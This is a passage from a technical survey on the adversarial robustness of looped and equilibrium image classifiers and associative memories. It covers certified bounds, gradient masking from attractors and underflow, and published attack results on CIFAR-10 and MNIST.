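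On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, the constrained network with L set to 1 misclassified 2.36% of unaltered images. The greatest sensitivity an attack found in it was 0.865, so the bound was close to tight. An unconstrained equilibrium network had a similar error of 2.08%, but an attack found a sensitivity of 239. When the attacker could add a perturbation of Euclidean length 5, the constrained network's error rose to 19.4% and the unconstrained one's to 48.75%. These errors are not certified, since a certificate for length 5 would need a margin of 7.1. They come from a single-step attack, which probably understates the damage. In support of this, a monotone network with an observed sensitivity of only 7.75 had a higher error under the attack, 55.8%, than the unconstrained network. The very steep regions of the unconstrained network may be rare, or the single step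 may have missed them.

*Exploiting Connections between Lipschitz Structures for Certifiably Robust Deep Equilibrium Models* (Havens, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports the share of test photographs that a network classifies correctly and certifies at several Euclidean radii. All of the networks in the table have L = 1.

| Network | Unaltered images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 108/255 | Radius 1 |
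|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, equilibrium network trained from scratch | 45.1% | 36.1% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, feedforward network | 65.4% | 55.5% | 36.3% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10, equilibrium network started from the feedforward one | 65.5% | 56.2% | 38.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100, equilibrium network started from a feedforward one | 40.3% | 29.1% | 15.3% | 4.1% |

These radii are small. A Euclidean radius of 36/255, spread evenly over all 3,072 color values, is about two thirds of a color level per value, while the usual limit allows eight levels. But networks without a constraint do far worse. Havens and colleagues estimate from one of Pabbaraju and colleagues' graphs that an unconstrained equilibrium network had a certified accuracy of roughly 10% at a radius of 0.01, about a fourteenth of 36/255.

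The loop contributes little to the performance of the best equilibrium network in the table. Havens and colleagues rewrote a trained feedforward network as an equilibrium network with the same outputs, then trained it a little further at a very low learning rate. In the rewritten network, W is strictly lower triangular, so information only moves forward from layer to layer and the geometric series ends after finitely many terms. Feedback can only have entered during the further training, which added about one or two percentage points of certified accuracy. The network trained as a loop from the beginning did much worse. The guarantee is real, but it comes from the bound on L, which a network without a loop can also have.

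Other methods follow the whole set of allowed images through the network instead of relying on one Lipschitz constant. *Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022) replaces the loop with one of twice the size that computes a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the state. The paper proves that the tightest such limits are never looser than those from the Lipschitz constant, but it tests the method only on MNIST. Using a related technique, *CerDEQ* (Li et al., 2022) certified 35.28% of CIFAR-10 test images at the customary perturbation size of 8/255. The best adversarially trained network keeps 75.28% under AutoAttack, but that figure is an upper limit on its robustness, while the certified share is a lower limit. On Tiny ImageNet, which has larger images and 200 classes, the certified share fell to 5.55%.

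Certifying large networks of this kind has been difficult from the beginning. *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification* (2021) describes the Lipschitz bound as the only tool then available for certifying these networks, and offers a more precise one based on semidefinite programming, a computationally demanding type of optimization. A few months later, Müller, Staab and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Certification of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models*, judged the existing methods either imprecise or severely limited in scale, and proposed a faster verifier. Havens and colleagues could not apply their method to Tiny ImageNet, because rewriting a convolutional network as a loop turns its small filters into filters as large as the image. Every certificate also requires solving for an end point, which takes a lot of computation for large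 networks.

Three papers from 2026 continue the work on guarantees. *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks* covers monotone networks whose numbers have been rounded to save memory. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* covers networks that process an image at several resolutions. *Certified Inference and Training for Deep Equilibrium Networks* presents a framework for certified computation in networks with a particular feedback structure. For arbitrary feedback, the framework still requires separate proofs that the equation is well behaved and that the computed values are accurate.

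### Equilibrium networks without guarantees

Most equilibrium networks have no bound on μ or ρ, and their solver may not converge. When Yang and colleagues trained such networks on adversarial examples for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the solver converged more slowly, and in some networks it didn't converge at all. In a network trained with the implicit gradient and eight forward solver steps, another update after the last step would still have changed the state by more than 75% of its length. The network gave usable answers anyway because it had learned to classify from the state where the solver stopped.

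This network's accuracy was 78.24% on unaltered images, but it rose to 79.97% under ten steps of PGD with the implicit gradient and 80.10% under a thousand. The attack was following the gradient at an end point that the network had never reached. When Yang and colleagues instead backpropagated through a few extra steps of the update, ten-step PGD reduced accuracy to 37.07%. Square, the gradient-free search in AutoAttack, reduced it to 5.95%.

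Running the solvers longer fixed this problem. With 18 forward and 20 backward steps, the two kinds of gradient gave almost the same accuracy, 39.92% and 40.00%, and Square lowered accuracy less than PGD did. But the extra steps slowed training, which ran at less than a fifth of the original speed with fifty steps each way. A stronger penalty on the size of the state Jacobian did not restore convergence in the eight-step network, even at eight times the usual weight. The solver did converge in eight steps when the network was trained with the extra-step gradient.

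Even converged networks had the weakness described earlier. Their forward and backward solvers run separately, so the implicit gradient misleads attackers when the defender classifies from an intermediate state. Yang and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. One method updates a gradient estimate alongside the forward solver, using the same approximate inverse Jacobian. The other backpropagates through a few steps that start from an intermediate state. The table gives their accuracies in percent, and the last column covers these corrected attacks as well as Square and AutoAttack.

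| Training and state used for the label | Unaltered images | PGD with the implicit gradient | Lowest under other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit gradient, 8 steps, final state | 78.24 | 79.97 | 5.95 |
| Implicit gradient, 50 steps, final state | 73.51 | 37.29 | 36.70 |
| Implicit gradient, 50 steps, early state | 86.98 | 74.04 | 12.44 |
| Extra-step gradient, 8 steps, final state | 78.03 | 48.03 | 37.27 |
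| Extra-step gradient, 8 steps, early state | 79.57 | 54.01 | 25.41 |

Stopping the fifty-step network early nearly doubled its accuracy under ordinary PGD and also improved its accuracy on unaltered images. But against an attack aimed at the early state, stopping early was the worst choice for that network. None of this requires a vanishing gradient, because input injection keeps the last terms of the sum from vanishing.

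The most robust version averaged the states from all solver steps. The smaller of its two sizes kept 47.12% accuracy under PGD and 48.37% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.58% and 48.51% for an ordinary network of similar size. The larger kept 51.70% and 54.09%, compared with 56.60% and 52.19%. Yang and colleagues call this competitive, which is fair, but the larger network leads only under AutoAttack. If each network is judged by its lower figure, the equilibrium networks are slightly behind at both sizes. AutoAttack was also weaker than ten-step PGD against them, which is a bad sign because it is normally stronger. Yang and colleagues suspect that AutoAttack adapts too closely to the approximate gradients they supplied, so the true robustness may be somewhat lower.

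Without adversarial training, an equilibrium network with 92.53% accuracy on unaltered images fell to 0% under ordinary ten-step PGD. Converging to an end point does not by itself protect a network if changing the image moves the end point too far. *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?* (Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same judgment about later work, which often adds adversarial training or other techniques to make equilibrium networks robust.

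### Feedback and predictive-coding classifiers

Some classifiers modeled on feedback in the brain read the image only once, while others use it at every step. CNN-F reads the image in its first pass and then works on corrected features, so the gradient through the whole loop, which Huang and colleagues used in one of their attacks, is a product of Jacobians with no new terms from the image. In the predictive-coding networks of Choksi and colleagues, the image stays fixed as the lowest layer and corrects the layers above it at every step, so the gradient is a sum with a term from each step. Mansingh and colleagues describe the robustness gains of such networks as marginal.

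Mansingh and colleagues' own network also holds the image fixed. Its layers exchange signals in both directions until they settle into a steady state, which determines the label. They attacked it by differentiating the prediction after a chosen number of time steps with respect to the image. The attack became stronger as they included more steps, up to about 70, and then stopped improving. They explain this plateau by noting that the prediction no longer changes in the steady state, so neither does the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. That derivative is only one factor of the input gradient. The other factor, the derivative of the prediction with respect to the image, is the sum over steps. If the loop contracts near its steady state, this sum also converges, so one would expect a correct gradient to produce a plateau.

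Without adversarial training, the network averaged 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 across four types of attack and all perturbation sizes. A similar feedforward network averaged 43%, and the best adversarially trained one 61%. These averages include very weak attacks, so they are not comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255. The adversarially trained networks were more robust under PGD and AutoAttack. The evidence for real robustness is still better than for most feedback networks, because the attacks included Square, which needs no gradient. However, Mansingh and colleagues ran Square on only 600 images from each dataset.

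## Contraction toward a manifold and toward separate end points

Two of the ways a loop without input injection can contract and still classify shrink the input gradient but have very different effects on robustness. Contracting only in directions that lead away from the set of natural images can move the decision boundary farther from the image, whereas contracting toward separate end points can reduce the gradient to almost nothing without moving the boundary.

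### Projection onto a surface

Most purification defenses assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. A change to an image can be on-manifold, moving along this surface to another natural image, or off-manifold, moving perpendicular to it.

If the surface is flat, the ideal defense is the projection P, which moves every point to the nearest point on the surface. P preserves on-manifold changes and erases off-manifold ones, so it has one singular value of 1 for each dimension of the surface, and the rest are 0. If natural CIFAR-10 images formed a flat surface with 100 dimensions, 100 of P's 3,072 singular values would be 1 and the other 2,972 would be 0.

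The projection P equals its own transpose, so the input gradient is Pg, the on-manifold part of the classifier's gradient g. If g pointed in a random direction, Pg would have about 18% of its length, the square root of 100/3,072. Projecting again changes nothing, so a loop of a thousand projections has the same gradient as a single one. Projection therefore can't explain a gradient that keeps shrinking as the loop count grows.

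Real loops usually take partial steps toward the surface. With a step fraction η between 0 and 1, the update is

T(x) = x + η(Px − x)

Each step multiplies off-manifold changes by 1 − η and does not affect on-manifold changes. After K steps, the singular values are 1 and (1 − η)^K. With η = 0.5, ten steps reduce the off-manifold singular values to about 0.001, so the gradient is very close to Pg.

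Lin, Yeap and Kiringa prove in *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (2026) that a loop of such projections, each followed by an activation function such as tanh, never increases the Euclidean distance between two inputs. They add that a surface with fewer dimensions lets through less random noise. Neither fact offers much protection against an attacker, because a map that returns its input unchanged also never increases distances, and an attacker can put the whole perturbation along the surface, where the projection removes none of it.

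The guarantee also fails when the attack is subject to the usual limit on how much each color value can change. Suppose an image has three pixels, the surface is the line through (0, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1), and the score depends only on the first pixel, with gradient g = (1, 0, 0). The projection turns g into (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), which reduces its length from 1 to about 0.82. But an attacker who may change every pixel by ε can change the score by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. That sum rises from 1 to 4/3, because the first pixel of the projected image depends on all three original pixels. With 3,072 color values, a projection can increase this sum by a factor of up to 28.

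### What curvature changes

Natural images almost certainly do not form a flat surface. The simplest curved example is a circle of radius R in the plane. The projection moves each point along its radius to the circle. If a point at distance r from the center shifts slightly at right angles to the radius, its projection shifts R/r times as far. This ratio is the on-manifold singular value, so the value is 1 on the circle, below 1 outside it, and above 1 inside it.

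Partial steps have the same effect in the long run. Each step changes the radius from r to r′ = (1 − η)r + ηR and multiplies sideways changes by r′/r. The intermediate radii cancel in the product over all steps, leaving r_K/r₀, which approaches R/r₀ as the loop converges. The off-manifold factor is still (1 − η)^K. A loop that starts halfway between the center and the circle thus doubles sideways changes, however small its steps. The amplification grows without limit as the starting point approaches the center, because points on opposite sides of the center go to opposite sides of the circle.

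This gives an attacker an option that does not show up in the gradient at the original image. For an image on the circle, moving inward does not change the projected image, so the gradient has no inward component. But moving inward makes sideways movement more effective. With a perturbation of half the radius, the best combination of the two moves the projected point 30 degrees around the circle, compared with 26.6 degrees for a purely sideways move. With a perturbation slightly longer than the radius, the attacker can reach any point on the circle. Curvature therefore makes little difference for small perturbations, but it removes the protection entirely once the perturbation exceeds the radius of curvature.

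### A loop that moves the boundary away

Suppose natural images lie on the line x₂ = 0, and a classifier assigns classes by the sign of the score 0.1x₁ + x₂. At the point (1, 0), the score is 0.1 and its gradient is (0.1, 1), whose length is about 1.005. The shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary has length 0.1/1.005, or about 0.0995. Almost all of it is along x₂, a direction in which natural images do not vary.

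Now suppose a loop halves x₂ ten times before the classifier receives the point. The score becomes 0.1x₁ + x₂/1,024, and its gradient becomes (0.1, 0.00098). The gradient's length falls to 0.100, and the distance to the boundary grows to 1.00. If the attacker's limit applies to each coordinate separately, the distance grows from 0.091 to 0.99. To change the label, the attacker must now remove nearly all of x₁, the feature that distinguishes natural images from one another.

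The tenfold smaller gradient reflects a tenfold gain in robustness because the score is linear. Its gradient is the same at the boundary as at the image, so the score divided by the gradient's length is exactly the distance to the boundary. Gradient attacks still work against this loop, but they need a larger perturbation.

The gain depends on the classifier. A classifier that multiplied x₂ by 1,024 would cancel the loop's effect, as described earlier for uniform contraction. Training on images with x₂ = 0 does not encourage this. But if natural images varied slightly in x₂ and this variation helped to predict the label, training might well amplify the variation.

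In *Adversarial Purification by Consistency-aware Latent Space Optimization on Data Manifolds*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a learned version of such a projection. They use a consistency model, a relative of diffusion models that turns random noise into an image in a single step. For each input image, their loop searches for a noise vector from which the model generates a similar image, and the classifier receives only the generated image. The search penalizes vectors that don't look like ordinary noise, and a vote across several searches determines the label. They report robust accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 up to 6.54 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

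They argue that generated images lie close to clean ones and far from adversarial ones. Their evidence is a comparison of statistics over whole collections of images, which doesn't establish that the search finds an image of the right class for each input. The generator's surface may also contain adversarial examples. The defense also differs from an ideal projection. A consistency model's noise vector has as many entries as the image, so the vector's size does not force any singular value to 0, and keeping the search near natural images depends mostly on the penalty. The search compares its result with the input image at every step, which is a form of input injection, so a long search need not make the gradient vanish.

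### Separate end points

A loop with more than one end point can also contract in every direction around each image. An end point that attracts all sufficiently close starting points is an attractor, and the starting points it attracts form its basin of attraction. Banach's theorem does not apply to the whole loop, because the map must stretch distances somewhere between two basins.

The map T(x) = tanh(3x) is a one-dimensional example. It has attractors at about 0.995 and −0.995, and the classifier uses the sign of the end point. The point 0 is also a fixed point, but the slope there is 3, so the loop drives nearby points away from it. Positive starting points converge to 0.995 and negative ones to −0.995. The slope at either attractor is only about 0.0305. Starting from x = 0.05, the loop proceeds as follows:

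| Steps K | State | Derivative of the state with respect to the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 0.419 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 6.03 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 0.995 | 2.6 × 10⁻²⁵ |

Lowering the starting point by slightly more than 0.05 makes it negative and flips the class. Dividing the final state by the final derivative, as in the linear example, would put the boundary about 4 × 10²⁴ away. The loop does not make the classifier more robust, because tanh(3x) always has the same sign as x, so a classifier that used the sign of x directly would have the same boundary.

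The derivative is still correct. Moving the starting point from 0.05 to 0.06 changes the final state by less than 10⁻²⁶. A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, and inside a basin those surroundings all lead to the same end point, so the derivative doesn't show where the basin ends.

At the edge, x = 0, the derivative after 20 steps is 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, but it exceeds 1 only for starting points within about 10⁻⁷ of the edge. Someone who measured it at a thousand random points between −1 and 1 would almost certainly find only tiny values.

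An attack that uses the sign of the gradient would still succeed here, since the derivative has the right sign and 32-bit arithmetic can represent it. With more dimensions, even a correct gradient can point mostly in a direction that doesn't change the label. Let a second coordinate y start at 1 and halve at each step, and let the score be the final x plus 0.01 times the final y. After 20 steps, the derivative with respect to the starting value of y is about 10⁻⁸, far larger than the derivative for x. An attack that follows the raw gradient would therefore change almost only y, even if it rescaled the gradient to a fixed length. No realistic change to y flips the label, but a change of just over 0.05 to x does.

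Basins can provide real protection if the original classifier makes mistakes inside them. Suppose the classifier wrongly assigned the negative class to all points between 0.040 and 0.045. Without the loop, an attacker starting from 0.05 would need a change of only 0.005. The loop moves all these points to 0.995, where the classifier is right, so the required change rises to 0.05. Robustness then depends on the distance to the nearest basin with a different label, not on the size of the gradient inside the starting basin.

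The same loop can contract points toward a manifold at first and toward separate attractors later. If each step halves changes off the manifold and multiplies changes along it by 0.99, ten steps preserve 90% of the changes along the manifold, so the loop looks like a projection. After a thousand steps, only 0.004% of those changes remain, and points that first moved onto the manifold have drifted along it to an attractor.

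### Autoencoders that store their training images

Learned maps can develop basins without anyone designing them. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained autoencoders with far more weights than they needed to fit the training images, until the error was below 10⁻⁸. Each training image was then practically a fixed point. When they repeatedly fed a network's output back in as its input, the outputs converged to one of these images, even when the starting image was a damaged version.

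Radhakrishnan and colleagues checked the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at all 500 photographs stored by one network and confirmed that every photograph was an attractor. They found no other attractors when they started the loop from 40,000 unseen photographs and 20,000 images of pure noise, though other networks they trained did have additional ones. They also prove that infinitely many settings of the weights reproduce a training example exactly without making it an attractor, so fitting the data is not enough to produce attractors. Ordinary training favors settings that make the training examples attractors, and deeper and wider networks contract more strongly around the stored images.

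With unlimited steps, such a loop becomes a function that is constant within each basin, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. This is hard to see from a single pass. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that one pass over an unseen handwritten digit can return nearly the same digit, while the full loop returns a training image.

They did not present this as a defense, and they damaged the images only with noise and colored squares. Even when half of an image was damaged, the network recovered the original far more often than chance. Some damaged images lay outside the original's basin and converged to a different photograph that looked similar.

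In high dimensions, the recovery rates closely resembled those of a nearest-neighbor rule, which assigns each input to the closest stored image. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjecture that the basins have a similar shape. If so, one can calculate how far an image is from the edge of its basin. Let a be the closest stored image and b a stored image of another class. The boundary between them is the plane halfway between a and b, and its distance from an image x is

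(‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖)

If a and b are 12 apart, the stored image a is 6 from the boundary between them, but an unseen image at distance 10 from a and 10.5 from b is only 0.43 from it. Tests that try to recover stored images can therefore greatly overstate how well a defense protects the new images a classifier has to handle.

In *Semiotics Networks Representing Perceptual Inference*, Kupeev and Nitzany (2023) turned an iterated autoencoder into a classifier that labels each image by its end point. They argue that it resists adversarial examples because every image in a basin gets the same label. An image is safe if every basin within the attacker's reach has the correct label. They expect this to hold for most images when the training set is small and its examples differ greatly.

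The first part of this argument is sound, but Kupeev and Nitzany ran no attacks, and they base their expectation mainly on pictures of two-dimensional basins. They give a random label to any image that fails to converge to a training example, and count this as a failed attack. With ten classes, a random label is wrong nine times out of ten, so most of these attacks would succeed by the usual definition of robust accuracy. Failure to converge can be fairly common. In a smaller autoencoder they trained on odd digits, 247 of 2,000 starting points ended in repeating cycles.

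The basins also depend on the network and its inputs. *Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) proves that in certain autoencoders no wider than their input, every connected part of a basin extends to infinity. A basin in such a network therefore cannot be a bounded region around a training image, though this does not determine how close its nearest edge is. *Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders* (2020) reports that with several training examples, attractor formation depends on the norm of the inputs, so rescaling the pixel values may affect it.

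### Dense associative memories

John Hopfield's 1982 network is an older kind of loop, designed to have basins. It stores patterns of +1s and −1s as low points of an energy function, and it changes units one at a time, whenever this lowers the energy. *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016) replaced the original energy with one that depends on a higher power n of the overlap between the current state and each stored pattern. A pattern's influence grows roughly as its overlap to the power n − 1. For n = 2, a pattern with an overlap of 0.9 has 1.5 times the influence of one with an overlap of 0.6. For n = 30, it has about 128,000 times the influence, so the closest pattern almost entirely determines the update.

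Krotov and Hopfield tested this on handwritten digits in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017). They followed the gradient from each test image until the network switched to its second choice. For n = 2 or 3, the resulting images looked like the original digit with a little noise, while for n = 30 they looked like a blend of two digits. The network with n = 30 also correctly classified 97% of the adversarial images made for the networks with small n.

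This is evidence that the boundary of the network with n = 30 lies in more meaningful places, but it does not measure robust accuracy, because Krotov and Hopfield judged the size of the changes by eye and set no limit on them. When they followed a network's own gradient, they reached its boundary for practically every image, whatever the value of n, so the gradient was clearly useful to an attacker. The result also provides little evidence about loops. Their classifier holds the pixels fixed and updates its ten class units only once, so any robustness it has cannot come from repeated contraction.

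Krotov and Hopfield found that using the same high powers in ordinary deep networks helped less. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026) also warns against extending the robustness result to other networks. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) notes that basins can shrink and vanish when n is finite, and suggests further work on how n affects resistance to adversarial examples.

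Later theory explains why noise is a poor test of a basin. In *Dense Hopfield Networks in the Teacher-Student Setting* (2024), a network stores many noisy examples of one hidden pattern and must recover the pattern from a damaged copy. The attacker replaces a share ε of the copy's entries with those of a single stored example, pushing the state straight toward a competing attractor. For one network with four-way interactions, recovery succeeds as long as

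ε < α^(1/3) / (α^(1/3) + 1)

where α is proportional to the number of stored examples. The limit is a third of the entries for α = 1/8 and half for α = 1, and simulations with 1,024 entries agreed well with it. Random changes of the same size are far less harmful because they do not point toward any attractor. The attack is also harmless when the stored examples are nearly identical to the hidden pattern, since reaching an example then amounts to recovering the pattern. This matches Krotov and Hopfield's finding for large n. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) notes that the model has only one hidden pattern, whereas describing misclassification fully would take at least two.

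Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, measured basins directly in a network with n = 3 that runs as a real loop. With few stored patterns, the network recovered a pattern half the time when 40% of its entries were wrong. With four times as many patterns, this threshold fell to 35%. In another test, an adversary corrupted some correct entries before each of ten passes. With 500 units and 1,250 patterns, the network always recovered when the adversary corrupted 12% of the units each time, and never when it corrupted 19%.

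Gaikwad found the same thresholds for a stronger and a weaker adversary, and concludes that the basin's edge matters, rather than the adversary's strategy. That conclusion seems too broad, because both adversaries preferred vulnerable units and neither steered toward another stored pattern, the attack that was so effective in the teacher-student analysis. The stored patterns were also random, and Gaikwad reports that recovery deteriorates much faster with correlated patterns such as CIFAR-10 images.

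Lin and colleagues attacked a memory network that stores real photographs. The network encodes an image, reduces each entry of the code to its sign, runs a Hopfield-type loop and decodes the result. With 100 stored photographs and changes of up to 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, its mean squared error under PGD was 0.0064, compared with about 0.13 for two other memory networks. In a test with 500 stored photographs and random noise, removing the loop raised the error from 0.11 to 0.31.

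Lin and colleagues computed all the attacks on a separate autoencoder because they considered direct gradients through such loops less stable. The test therefore measures only whether perturbations made for another network transfer to this one. Their proof about distances does not establish robustness to attacks computed on this network itself, because it covers the projection loop but not the sign step before it. The sign step can turn a tiny change in the code into a jump from −1 to +1, and its derivative is zero everywhere except at that jump.

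## When a small gradient becomes a wrong one

A loop with separate end points can shrink the input gradient enormously and still leave every sign correct. Sign-based PGD therefore still works with gradient entries around 10⁻²⁰, but it stalls once they become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

### Underflow

A computer stores a number as a fraction times a power of two, and the exponent has a limited range. Numbers lose digits below the format's smallest normal number and become zero (underflow) below its smallest subnormal number. The last column of the table gives the loop count at which backpropagation through the tanh(3x) loop, started at 0.05, first returns a gradient of exactly zero.

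| Format | Smallest normal number | Smallest subnormal number | Steps until the gradient is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (half precision) | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 |
| 32-bit | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 34 |
| 64-bit (double precision) | 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ | 217 |

Some hardware replaces subnormal numbers with zero to save time, and the 32-bit gradient then disappears after 29 steps. A different 16-bit format, bfloat16, has nearly the same range as the 32-bit format but stores fewer digits.

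Attacks with a Euclidean limit can fail earlier. They usually divide the gradient by its length, and computing the length requires squaring each entry. In 32-bit arithmetic, the square of any entry smaller than about 2.6 × 10⁻²³ rounds to zero. In the tanh loop this happens after 19 steps, when the gradient itself is still usable. Adding a small constant such as 10⁻¹⁰ to the length, to avoid dividing by zero, makes the attack's steps negligible even sooner.

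### A saturated loss

The gradient can also be zero before it enters the loop. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability p that softmax gives the true class. Its derivative with respect to the true class's score is p − 1. With two classes and a logit margin of m, this equals −1/(1 + eᵐ), or about −0.000045 for a margin of 10. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, and this derivative becomes zero. The derivative for the wrong class can stay nonzero up to a margin of about 104. Between these margins, the attack follows a gradient that accounts for raising the wrong class's score but not for lowering the true one's.

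Defensive distillation, a well-known defense, owed its apparent success to this effect. It trains a network with a softmax that divides all scores by a temperature T, often 100, and drops the division when the network is in use. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reports that the defense reduced the success rate of one attack on handwritten digits from 97% to 0.45%. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on fewer than 1.5% of images.

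*Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that training had compensated for the division by T by making the scores much larger. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before applying softmax and made two smaller changes to the attack. The distilled network then assigned 96.4% of the attacked images to the wrong class the attacker had chosen, compared with 86% for an ordinary network under the same attack.

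Their longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), confirms that the gradients were usually so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded them to zero. Attacks based on the scores before softmax succeeded on every image, including on CIFAR-10. Distillation may have had a small real effect, since the average Euclidean perturbation needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.33 to 0.60. The fast gradient sign method still failed after the division by T, for reasons Carlini and Wagner could not explain, so a nonzero gradient is not necessarily useful.

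Ordinary training can also saturate the loss. *Busting the Paper Ballot* studies networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For one 20-layer network, the first gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 test bubbles. A version of PGD with cross-entropy left the network's accuracy at 100% at every perturbation size, even when the attacker could replace the whole image. When the loss was instead the difference between the two class scores, the attack reduced accuracy to 50% at 64/255 and to zero at 255/255. Accuracy under this attack was still 100% at 8/255, so the network may have been robust to small perturbations, but the zero gradient was not evidence of that.

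More recent attacks rescale the scores for each image. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies all scores by t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two highest scores and t is chosen to make the gradient of this gap as large as possible in the loss. With two classes, the best t is always about 1.28. One CIFAR-10 defense kept 79.12% accuracy under PGD with cross-entropy but only 40.12% with the rescaled scores. For most adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, rescaling lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points.

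Yu and colleagues attribute these gains to smaller floating-point errors. This is plausible for the drop of 39 points but less convincing for the small drops. Rounding error is proportional to the size of the stored number, so a small gradient is no less precise than a large one until it nears underflow. Rescaling the scores also changes how much weight softmax gives each wrong class, which changes the gradient's direction even in exact arithmetic.

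### Directions that disappear

Most loops shrink a gradient faster in some directions than in others. If the largest singular value of each step is 0.8 and the smallest is 0.2, as in the earlier two-pixel map, each step makes the fastest-shrinking part four times smaller relative to the slowest-shrinking part. A gradient of (1, −0.5) starts with an opposed part three times as large as its shared part, but after about 13 steps the opposed part is smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit entries. *Busting the Paper Ballot* notes that PyTorch, the most popular machine-learning software, by default computes convolutions in a format with fewer digits. At that precision, the opposed part falls below the rounding error after about seven steps.

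Rounding error from a strong direction swamps a weak one only if the two involve the same pixels. If each step multiplies one pixel's derivative by 0.8 and another's by 0.2, both derivatives stay accurate until they underflow, because the computer stores each with its own exponent.

After many steps, one singular value of the whole loop is often much larger than the rest. Every input gradient then lies along nearly the same line, whichever class the attacker targets. Some attacks target each wrong class in turn to get different search directions, but here they get only one direction and its opposite.

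In a linear loop this barely weakens the attack, because the lost directions have almost no effect on the loop's output for any perturbation within the limit. Even a classifier that amplifies small differences cannot use them if the forward pass has rounded them away. The same is true of projection onto a flat surface, where the off-manifold singular values are zero for every image.

The attacker loses information when a direction has little effect on the score near the original image but a large effect elsewhere within reach. In the earlier two-coordinate example, after 20 steps of applying the tanh loop to x and halving y, the score's derivative is far larger for y, although only a change to x can realistically flip the label. If x and y are separate pixels, the sign function gives them steps of the same size and the attack succeeds.

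Suppose instead that the pixels are (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The derivative with respect to y dominates both entries of the gradient and gives them opposite signs. To lower the score, PGD lowers the first pixel and raises the second by the same amount. This changes only y, so x stays at 0.05 however many steps the attack takes. Lowering both pixels by 0.036 would make x negative and flip the label. Exact arithmetic would produce the same signs, so higher precision does not help.

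### Loops that expand

Even when a loop's state is converging, the error of its derivative can grow with the number of steps before it shrinks. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) studies this effect. In the tanh loop, the derivative rises from 1 to 7.25 in two steps before falling toward its limit of zero. An attacker who differentiates only the first few steps of a long loop to save computation may therefore get a badly wrong gradient.

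In a chaotic loop, tiny differences grow exponentially even though the states stay within bounds. If differences double at each step, eight steps enlarge a change of 1/255, a single color level, to about the full range from 0 to 1. The gradient is correct for much smaller changes, but it does not predict the effect of a PGD step of 2/255. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) attributes such exploding gradients to the Jacobian itself, not to inaccurate computation.

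*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) observed this in a simulated walking robot. Even in double precision, the variance of the gradient grew exponentially with the number of simulated steps. Training with gradients through 400 steps failed. Cutting off backpropagation after fewer steps worked, but only within a narrow range of lengths. Limiting the gradient's size did not help, which fits the warning in *PIPPS* (2019) that this cannot solve the problem if the gradients have become random. The sign function in PGD also limits only the size of a step, so it does not protect against chaos either.

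Metz and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function

0.1 · sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

which is a wide bowl with ripples. For w = 100, the ripples have slopes of up to 3.2, while the bowl's slope is at most 0.2 between −10 and 10. The derivative at a single point therefore says almost nothing about the way to the bottom. Averaging the function over random shifts of about 0.3 removes the ripples. One can estimate the slope of this average from function values alone, and for strongly rippled functions such estimates vary less than averaged derivatives. But they become less efficient as the number of dimensions grows, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

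Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, present chaos as part of a defense. Their purifier applies the update

Xₖ₊₁ = Xₖ − (τ²/2) · ∇U(Xₖ) + τZₖ

The defense purifies each image with 1,500 steps of Langevin sampling, using a learned energy function, fresh random noise at each step and a step size τ of 0.01. It then averages the class scores over 150 runs. On CIFAR-10, it had 84.12% accuracy on unaltered images and 54.90% at 8/255 under the paper's strongest attack. That attack used BPDA and treated the purifier as the identity function in the backward pass, so it did not differentiate the loop. With 100 steps or fewer, the purifier provided almost no robustness.

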